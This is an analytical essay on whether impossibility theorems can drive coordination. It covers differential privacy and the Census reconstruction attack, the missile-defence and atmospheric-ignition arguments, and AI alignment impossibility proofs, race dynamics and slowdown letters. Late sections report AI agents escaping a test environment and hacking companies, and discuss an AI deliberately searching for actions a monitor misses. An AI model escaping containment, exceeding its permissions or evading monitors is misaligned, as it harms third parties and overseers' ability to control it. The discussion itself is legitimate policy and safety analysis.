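Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed the definition, *differential privacy*, in 2006. According to Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures*, her work was the first to make privacy mathematically rigorous. It limits how much one person's data can affect what the owner publishes. Let M be a method of publishing statistics that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for any set S of possible publications,

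Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a company publishes that 12 of its employees have diabetes. Sam leaves, and the company publishes a new figure of 11. Anyone who knows that only Sam left can work out that Sam has diabetes.

The company could instead add a random number to each count. It adds 0 a third of the time, +1 or −1 a sixth of the time each, +2 or −2 a twelfth of the time each, and so on, halving the probability at every step. A colleague who knows about the other 11 employees and wonders about Sam would face these probabilities:

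| Published count | Probability if Sam has diabetes (12) | Probability if not (11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 17% |
| 11 | 17% | 33% |
| 12 | 33% | 17% |
| 13 | 17% | 8% |

Every possible count is exactly twice as likely in one case as in the other, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If the colleague starts out 50% sure that Sam has diabetes, no single count can make them more than 67% sure either way. But if the company publishes ten counts that include Sam, with new noise each time, the factor of 2 can grow to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The company therefore has to set a total limit for all its statistics and divide it among them.

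The noise here is usually only one or two people, which makes no difference to the population of a city but a large difference to a block of 12 people.

### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The Census Bureau protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping the locations of some households before tabulating the data. It then published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. It was stricter about releasing individual records, even with names removed, because it assumed that totals revealed much less.

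Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record, with ages grouped into ranges, was exactly right.

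On these blocks, 3.4 million people shared their sex and age with nobody else and differed in race or ethnicity from the most common group there. The attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. In less favourable versions of the test, accuracy for people like this fell to about 60%.

The Bureau had run earlier versions of this attack before the 2020 census, and announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy. This was 14 years after the theorem, and the Bureau seems to have needed an attack on its own data as well as a proof before changing its method. Abowd and colleagues say theirs is the first demonstration by a national statistical agency that the attack Dinur and Nissim predicted works on this scale.

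The Bureau also compared differential privacy with more swapping and with suppression (leaving some figures out). Abowd and colleagues found that the alternatives either failed to stop the attack or damaged the figures too much for drawing voting districts. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it preserved the most useful data, not because of its elegant mathematics. The formal guarantee was weak. For the redistricting data about people, the Bureau set ε at about 17, which allows one person's record to change a probability by a factor of more than 20 million. Evidence that the Bureau's own attack no longer worked was probably more reassuring than the formal guarantee.

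### The objections

The Bureau's early headline figures were larger. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) explains that the Bureau had assumed an attacker with a list of names and addresses as good as its own. Such an attacker could put names to 238 million records and would be correct for about 180 million of them, or 58% of the population. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

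Some demographers disagreed. Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that much of this success was luck. Most blocks are so segregated that guessing the most common race and ethnicity for everyone on a block is right 77.8% of the time. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each gives people different identities. Critics could also check little at first, because the Bureau didn't release details of its procedure until 2021.

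These are good objections to the 58% figure, but they are much weaker against the 2023 results. An attacker who can confirm that a reconstruction is exact doesn't have to consider alternative reconstructions. And guessing the most common race and ethnicity would give the wrong answer for all 3.4 million people who stood out.

Demographers also complained that the noise made figures for small places less accurate. In 2021 Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, arguing that the state was entitled to accurate figures for drawing its districts. Three federal judges refused to block the method, largely because Alabama couldn't yet show any harm from data that the Bureau hadn't released. The state later dropped the case.

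### The ban on noise

The dispute became much more political in October 2025, when Senator Jim Banks claimed that a "shady 'privacy' formula" had scrambled the 2020 census and given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The Bureau adds no noise to the state populations that determine how many seats each state gets, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*. Steven Ruggles, who had criticized the Bureau's experiment, said that neither differential privacy nor swapping could affect the number of seats. America First Legal, a group co-founded by a senior Trump aide, was also suing in Florida to revise the 2020 figures and keep the Bureau's privacy methods out of the 2030 census, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026).

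On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must prefer *coarsening*, such as rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, so the Census Bureau can't return to its 2010 method.

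The order included no reason, but according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), Bureau officials later justified it by saying that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain, and that the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail is a policy choice. The second point is a fair description of the theorem, which shows that an agency can't have all three but not which one it should give up.

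Officials can ban noise, but the law still requires the Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. Rounding doesn't avoid the theorem, because the proof assumes only that the errors are small, whatever their source. Rounding to the nearest 10 changes a figure by at most 5, so with 1,000 people and an answer for every group, an attacker would still get at least 980 secrets right. The Bureau will therefore have to publish fewer or much less detailed statistics about small groups, or accept more risk. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves practice closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

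How much is lost depends on the data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to adopt noise for its company surveys, but says that grouping and rounding let it publish more. Census data are harder to protect because they cover everybody in great detail. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that Census Bureau leaders told statisticians in August that they weren't discontinuing any products. But the Bureau published the 2025 figures from its main annual survey six weeks late, and Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the Bureau has no date for the next batch. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau promises a trial version by mid-2027 of its new method for the 2030 census.

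Data users also have reason to doubt that the order is purely technical. In August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026) reports that a senator has asked the department to explain why.

### "No technical solution"

In 1964 Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, both former senior government advisers on science and weapons, wrote in Scientific American that the arms race was making both sides more powerful and less secure. In their professional judgement, this dilemma had "no technical solution". Each side would answer the other's new weapons with more of its own, so the two governments had to negotiate.

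In his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, and little or no change in people's values. His simplest example of a problem without one was noughts and crosses. No player can guarantee a win against a perfect opponent without breaking the rules, for instance by drugging the opponent. Hardin argued that population growth also had no technical solution, and that people would have to agree on rules and enforce them.

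A computer can prove the claim about noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, but nobody has a proof like this for population growth or the arms race. Wiesner and York described an obstruction supported by argument and experience, so other experts could reasonably dispute it.

Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe gave a more detailed argument about missile defence in Scientific American in March 1968. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow objects down, so a light metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the attacker hides the warhead inside one of twenty balloons, the defender may need twenty interceptors to be sure of hitting it. Their argument resembles the proofs in Lynch's survey, in which a machine has to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

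Time's *The ABM* explains that the balloons slow down once they reach the atmosphere, so radar can then pick out the warheads. But waiting until then leaves the defender so little time that an interceptor can protect only a small area. The attacker can also use dummy warheads or clouds of metal strips to confuse the radar. Garwin and Bethe concluded that an attacker could defeat the planned defences for much less than they cost to build.

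Nuclear weapons also make a partly effective defence much less useful. The Arms Control Association gives an earlier example of air defences that destroyed a third of the attacking bombers over every ten sorties. This is only about 4% per sortie, but it was more than the attackers could accept. A defence that stopped 95% of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still let 50 through.

#### Did the argument produce the treaty?

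Not every expert agreed that attack was cheaper than defence. Donald Brennan, a former president of the Hudson Institute, argued in Time that even a flawed defence makes an attack more complicated and so less tempting. Leon Johnson, a retired general, wanted a defence against countries with only a few primitive missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Caesars Sieges and ABM* argued that attack and defence had taken turns being stronger throughout history. This is a good reason not to assume that either side's advantage is permanent, but it doesn't show how to tell a warhead from a decoy balloon.

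Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, largely accepted that the Soviet Union could overcome a large American missile defence by building more missiles. Under political pressure, he still announced a smaller defence in 1967, with China as the stated threat. People near the planned sites didn't want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In 1969 Richard Nixon moved the system to missile bases, and it survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. Scientists' testimony probably helped make the vote close, but so did the system's cost during an expensive war in Vietnam.

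The Soviet government also had to agree. In 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected the idea that defensive weapons were a problem. By 1972 Soviet leaders had reason to limit a technology in which the United States was ahead, and Nixon could offer to give up a system he was already building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and later only one.

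The engineering argument made the treaty easier to accept, because neither side seemed to be giving up much protection. It probably didn't determine the treaty's timing or terms. If the argument had been enough by itself, each country could have stopped building defences without a treaty.

When Ronald Reagan proposed missile defences in space, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues argued in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984) that such defences were unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would expand the arms race. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until 2002, when George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it. He wanted to stop a few missiles from a small hostile state, much as Johnson had in the 1960s, rather than a full Soviet attack. The original argument only partly applied to this smaller goal, although Garwin thought that small states could also use balloons as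 decoys.

### Would the bomb ignite the air?

While physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that it might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. He took this to colleagues including Bethe, and they decided that it couldn't happen, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. The army exploded the bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

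Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a secret report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. They compared how fast very hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react, and loses energy when hot electrons emit radiation, most of which escapes. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

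They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and that all the energy released stays in the same place. Even so, the energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees.

No bomb they were considering could heat enough air to that temperature. Doing so would have required completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball of that size, the radiation would also take more energy from the electrons on its way out. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary as saying that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started".

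The 1.6 is a ratio of energies under pessimistic assumptions, not a probability of disaster. A popular figure of three chances in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article and doesn't appear in the report.

Teller and his colleagues also acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking. Physicists could miss a reaction. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had treated one form of lithium as inert.

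In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory asked what would make it possible to ignite the oceans. They found it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as the real oceans contain. This is much more reassuring than a factor of 1.6, because it shows how far the real world is from the dangerous case.

### Who had to be convinced?

The three arguments had very different audiences, which matters for proposals to seek a comparable proof about AI.

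| | Census | Missile defence | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to accept the argument | The Bureau, and later the Commerce Department | Two rival governments and the US Senate | A small group of physicists and their superiors |
| Who could check it | Anyone for the theorem, but only the Bureau for the match with real answers | Outside engineers, except for secret details | Very few people before the test |
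| What else the institution could do | Add noise or publish less | Rely on the threat of retaliation, and limit defences by treaty | Delay or abandon the bomb |

Census officials and supporters of missile defence had to give something up if they accepted the argument against their plans, so they had good reason to look for mistakes. Critics also tested both arguments in public for years. The physicists' argument let them continue their wartime work, and secrecy kept most potential critics from testing it. Their conclusion was right, but this was a poor way to check a claim on which everyone's life depended. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk looked "exceedingly weak".

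Having alternatives also helped these institutions act. The Bureau could act on the theorem because Dwork and others had already developed a way to publish useful statistics despite it. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit missile defences because they already had another way to deter an attack, and because each could check by satellite that the other had stopped building the large radars such defences need.

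## Can an impossibility result justify asking AI developers to coordinate?

Jessica Taylor thought an obstruction in AI alignment would be useful in politics as well as research. If researchers found a fundamental reason why aligned AI can't compete with unaligned AI, they could use it to convince others to coordinate. That would be a *coordination demand*, a call for several developers or states to limit or delay a technology together because none would do so alone.

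Wei Dai doubted that an impossibility result would get AI developers to coordinate. If researchers found a design that nobody could align, and explained why, he expected the people who needed convincing to reply that there was almost certainly another way to build a competitive aligned AI. Christiano agreed that such an argument would show, at best, that one research programme was dangerous. He thought this could be enough, because people might move to a safer programme, or continue with the dangerous one and accept that they needed other measures to avert the risk.

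Which of them is right depends largely on how much of the field the programme covers. The leading AI companies all train large neural networks, so they would find it hard to ignore a proof about every such network, but a proof about one training method would leave them plenty of others. Moving to a safer programme helps only if that programme is competitive. Otherwise the developers who move will lose to those who don't, and developers will need an agreement after all.

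### How much would a theorem change people's minds?

The dispute is partly quantitative. Suppose a developer believes that at most one class of methods would work, and that there is a 50% chance a safe and competitive method exists. We can represent this as 100 equally likely worlds, 50 with such a method and 50 without.

Researchers then prove that several classes of methods can't work. If those classes accounted for 60% of the chance that a method exists, the proof eliminates 30 of the 50 worlds with a method. That leaves 20 with a method and 50 without, so the chance that one exists falls to 20/70, or about 29%. If the classes accounted for only 10%, the chance that a method exists falls to 45/95, or about 47%, and the developer has little reason to act differently. Dai expected most people to react as if they were in the second case.

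If the initial chance is p and the theorem rules out a share r of it, the new chance is p(1 − r)/(1 − pr).

| Initial chance that a method exists | After ruling out 10% of it | After ruling out 60% | After ruling out 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 31% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 0.6% |

People who start at 10% hardly need a theorem to persuade them. Optimists who start at 90% would still put the chance at almost one in three after losing 95% of what they were hoping for. They will probably also dispute r, because the theorem doesn't specify it and their favourite method may be one that nobody has proved anything about.

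Assuming that only one class can work makes a modest difference. If ten classes had equal and independent chances, ruling out six would lower the developer's estimate from 50% to 24% instead of 29%. A theorem can matter more than the formula suggests if the reason behind it seems to apply to other methods. Following Demski's advice to look for counterexamples that defeat many similar proposals would therefore help with persuasion too.

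### When would developers stop racing?

A developer who accepts that a technology is dangerous may still build it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI companies are in roughly this position.

Suppose two similar developers must each decide whether to race to build a more powerful AI or wait. Without a disaster, they get 6 points each if both wait and 4 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. But if either races, a disaster may occur, which leaves both with −20. The table shows one developer's average score.

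| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both wait | It races, rival waits | It waits, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | −6 | −3.2 |
| 100% | 6 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If there is no danger, each developer does 4 points better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had waited, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

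If the chance of disaster is 30%, a developer whose rival waits should wait too, since waiting has a payoff of 6 and racing a payoff of 1. But if the rival races, the developer faces the danger anyway and does slightly better by racing for a share of the gains. Each will wait only if it expects the other to. If disaster is certain, a developer gains nothing by racing, whatever its rival does.

If a developer's rival is waiting, the developer does better to wait too once the chance of disaster is above about 13%, so a theorem that rules out only some safe methods could change its decision. Suppose a developer believes that racing causes a disaster exactly when no safe method exists, and is 90% sure that one does. It then puts the chance of disaster at 10% and prefers to race. If a theorem rules out methods that account for 60% of the probability it gave to a safe method existing, the chance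 of disaster rises to 22%, and the developer now prefers to wait if its rival does. If those methods account for only 10% of that probability, the chance rises to just 11%, and the developer still races.

But this works only if both developers believe the theorem and think it matters. If one still puts the danger at 5%, it will race, and the other will then do better by racing too, even if it puts the danger at 22%. Each also has to know that the other is convinced, and a company might claim to be worried just to slow its rivals down. A proof that anyone can check would help, but it wouldn't show whether a rival has stopped, so the developers would still need some way to inspect each other.

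The table assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing developer adds a separate risk, waiting can be better even when the rival races. With these payoffs, waiting is better in that case when each developer's risk is above about 17%.

### A prize for proving that alignment is impossible

*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. It considers what might have happened if Manhattan Project physicists had shown, in a way everyone could see was correct, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Governments might have secured the world's uranium, searched for enrichment plants and severely punished anyone who built one. The paper argues that a clear proof about AI would likewise make it much easier to regulate companies and influence states. The prize would be paid only if someone found a proof,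 but the search might still produce ideas for aligning AI.

One reader objected that alignment must be possible, because developers could simulate the most moral and intelligent people at 10,000 times normal speed. The author replied that the simulated people might go wrong at 20,000 or 30,000 times normal speed, as they gained more power and faced new temptations. The proof should therefore show that nobody can *guarantee* human control as AI becomes more capable.

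A proof that no test works for every AI would be easier to find, but developers could also more easily continue despite it. Another reader pointed out that they need only one aligned AI, not a test that works for all of them. A developer could also admit that it had no guarantee but say it was 99.9% certain that its AI was safe. The reader added that if everybody agreed not to launch a powerful AI without a mathematical proof of safety, the supporters of restraint would already have mostly won.

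The author imagined a senator confronting the head of an AI company with the theorem. A reader replied that the company would say one of the theorem's assumptions didn't apply to its system and another was pure science fiction. The author agreed that this was a problem and planned to work backwards from the imagined conversation to find a theorem that a company couldn't dismiss so easily.

Even people who accept all the assumptions may disagree about what to conclude. Another reader recalled the split reaction when economists proved that, under very demanding conditions, supply can equal demand for every product at once. Some concluded that competitive markets were a poor guide to policy because the conditions were so unrealistic, while others concluded that markets work perfectly in theory and so probably work well in practice.

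Readers also persuaded the author that a proof that alignment is possible should win the prize, which would at least make the contest look less like a campaign. To assess either kind of proof, the judges would first need precise definitions of alignment and human-level AI, which the author expected to be harder to get than the $10 million. As with other impossibility proofs, agreeing on the definitions might be the most useful part of the project.

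### From a theorem to a demand

Somebody who wins the prize and then asks developers to hold back needs five claims:

1. The theorem is correct.
2. Its scope includes the systems that developers are going to build.
3. Every relaxation is too dangerous or too costly.
4. Building the systems anyway would do very great harm.
5. Joint restraint is feasible and better than the alternatives.

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Being certain of the theorem raises this only to 41%. Even a 33% chance might justify restraint if the harm is great enough, but most of the remaining doubt is about things no theorem can settle.

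Computers can increasingly check whether a theorem is correct, but it's harder to be confident that the theorem applies to the systems developers are building. As the existing theorems about uncontrollable AI show, a developer may learn little about its own program from a sound proof that no test works for every program. Developers can also change their systems after researchers publish a result. One reader of the prize proposal worried that a proof about one kind of AI would be like a reason not to build atom bombs that didn't apply to hydrogen bombs.

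#### Is good enough good enough?

The claim about relaxations causes some of the sharpest disagreements. In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt uses Roman Yampolskiy's work to argue for a global pause in frontier AI development. Hunt says that safety can never be more than probabilistic, and that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. He put this to Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, who replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the line between them depends on how the technology develops.

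In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts much the same theorems as Hunt but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because complete control is impossible, Haider wants people to stop pursuing it and spend the money on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour, while accepting a small error rate.

Whether a small error rate is acceptable depends on what causes the errors. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. If an AI makes ten harmful mistakes a year, the monitor will miss one about every 100 years. If the AI is deliberately looking for a harmful action that the monitor misses, it may need to find only one. Haider's advice suits the case of accidental mistakes, while Hunt's fear applies to the case of a deliberate search. The theorems apply equally to both cases, so developers have to find out some other way which one they face.

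#### Is safe AI like perpetual motion?

A proof that nobody can fully control AI doesn't show that AI will do great harm, just as our inability to fully control cats doesn't make them a great danger. Remmelt Ellen, who has tried many times to summarize Forrest Landry's arguments, argues both that AI can't be controlled and that it would lead to disaster in the discussion of *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*.

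Ellen considers an AI that maintains itself and keeps learning. Its parts affect their surroundings in countless small ways. The AI needs other parts to detect and correct the harmful effects, but those parts have side effects of their own, so it can never keep track of everything. Checking also takes time, and a small effect can grow large in the meantime. Over many generations, changes that help the machinery survive will tend to last. Machines can tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, so Ellen expects conditions on Earth to drift until people can't live in them.

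A commenter replied that an aligned and very powerful AI would notice this danger and prevent it, instead of leaving the future to natural selection. Ellen answered that this assumes the AI has the ability in dispute, and that the burden of proof is on those who say it does.

Ellen is right that no controller can track everything, but many controllers don't need to. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C without tracking individual air molecules. To complete the argument, Ellen would have to show that some deadly effects grow faster than any AI could correct them. Ellen leaves out the formal reasoning to keep the case brief, so the obstruction is supported by argument rather than proof.

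Ellen compares researchers who keep trying to design safe AI to inventors who kept trying to build perpetual motion machines. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested extensively, but nobody has a comparably well-tested law about controlling AI. Ellen also admits that flying machines once seemed impossible, so history alone doesn't show whether safe AI is impossible or only seems so.

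Ellen's practical suggestion is more modest. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had spent tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, and Ellen asks whether it should spend a few million studying the possibility that none does. This seems reasonable even if one rejects the argument about machines and temperature. If the researchers failed to find a proof of impossibility, they might still learn which assumptions a solution would have to use.

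### Would a proof discourage work that might succeed?

Hunt goes much further than Ellen. He argues that safety research encourages companies to build ever more powerful AI, because they expect somebody to solve the problem in time. Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, disagreed, telling him that the research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the increase was more like from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

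Neither pair of numbers comes from a theorem. Stopping the research would halve the remaining chance if Yampolskiy's numbers are right, but would make almost no difference if Hunt's are. A mistaken belief that a problem is impossible can also delay its solution. Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication was disproved within a week, but a funding agency that believed it might not have paid anyone to look for a faster method.

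*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, supposes that powerful AI will arrive soon and that alignment research is nowhere near ready. One response is to spend more on the research. If progress grows with the square root of spending, which the author calls a wild guess, 20 times as much money would let researchers do 22 years' work in five. Another response is to slow AI down by persuading leading developers, restricting exports or threatening countries with sanctions.

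These measures are burdensome, so the author thinks false alarms would be very harmful. In the discussion, the author adds that false belief in doom can waste resources and stop people from finding creative solutions. But if the pessimists are right, they need to show it in a way that intelligent outsiders can easily check. A theorem would work well, provided that outsiders could also check that it applied.

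More money and time would help researchers find a competitive alignment method if the problem is merely hard, but not if they proved that no such method exists. They would then have to study relaxations of the problem, or ask developers to give up the most powerful systems permanently. So a proof of impossibility would justify asking much more of developers than a warning that researchers need more time would.

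A permanent agreement is also harder to keep than a temporary one. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody breaks an agreement, it has about a 90% chance of lasting two years but only an 8% chance of lasting 50.

### Is joint restraint feasible?

A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* doubted that governments would act on a careful argument. The commenter thought governments would restrict AI only after a very visible disaster, concentrated in time and place.

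Events in 2026 partly support this. One security breach seems to have influenced AI companies more in a few weeks than the containment theorem had in ten years. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development.

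Governments have been harder to persuade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, President Trump refused and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. This gives China some reason to be suspicious, and less reason to slow down if doing so means staying behind.

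Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is so hard. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI is a huge risk while their companies compete to build it. If these four agreed that they all wanted to stop, she asks, couldn't they persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check that everyone had stopped? She also asks what prevents them from talking to China's leader. Her post is mostly questions, but they are good ones because people often treat the difficulty as obvious.

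The payoff table suggests that at a 30% risk, all four could sincerely prefer a joint pause and still race, because none of them knows that the others will stop. Amodei's first proposal addresses this by having each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, so that they could check whether it was following its claimed safety practices. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk thought that companies were unlikely to slow their research but could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't help much if the danger came from systems that companies use internally.

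An agreement between companies may also need the government's help. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and an OpenAI employee who supports a slowdown gave competition law as an example. For agreements between countries, IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to check that both sides keep their promises. Work like this makes restraint more feasible even if nobody proves an impossibility result.

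### Demands that don't need a theorem

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement cites no theorem and doesn't need one, because it puts the burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence. Its supporters can point out that nobody has convinced most scientists that an alignment method works, without having to rule out every possible method. OpenAI also puts the burden on developers when it calls for safety cases before frontier training continues.

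A theorem could still affect a ban like this. A participant in the discussion of the prize later noted that a proof that nobody can guarantee human control would make it harder for scientists to reach the required consensus. The statement's supporters would then have to say whether "safely" means with a guarantee, which would make the ban permanent, or with a very small risk, in which case they would have to say how small.

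The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on July 28, 2026, asks for less. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. Its 1,224 original signatories, including Amodei, all worked at frontier AI companies. They want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

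*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's full text, which contains no theorem either. The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. This is the same reasoning as in the payoff table, applied to a real but unspecified risk. Because the letter doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet, people could sign it even if they disagreed about the size of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

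One signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. This reason resembles an obstruction, and ARC's breaker made a similar point about reporters that give the same answers in training. The signatory's "yet" leaves open that somebody may find such a test, but the argument for preparing a slowdown holds whether or not anyone does.

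Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. His comparison shows why a demand for restraint doesn't have to wait for an impossibility proof, since people can close a bridge without proving that it will fall. But restraining AI developers is harder than closing a bridge because no single authority controls them all.

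#### Buying time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress now, not just the ability to slow down. He gives two main reasons, neither of which is an impossibility result: AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had asked them to do. He warns that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that misbehaved in this way might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

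Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is optimistic because it assumes that researchers have something to find. A proof that no competitive alignment method exists would undermine it but strengthen the case for a longer ban. Supporters of a short delay and supporters of a permanent limit can sign some of the same letters, but such a proof could divide them.

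Since October, Amodei has become more explicit about his optimism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He accepts that these choices can never reduce the risk to zero, but thinks the right ones could make it very small.

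thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate for superintelligence. The existing control theorems can't decide between them. They rule out guarantees and perfect tests, which Amodei doesn't claim to have, and they don't say whether careful developers can make the risk small enough.
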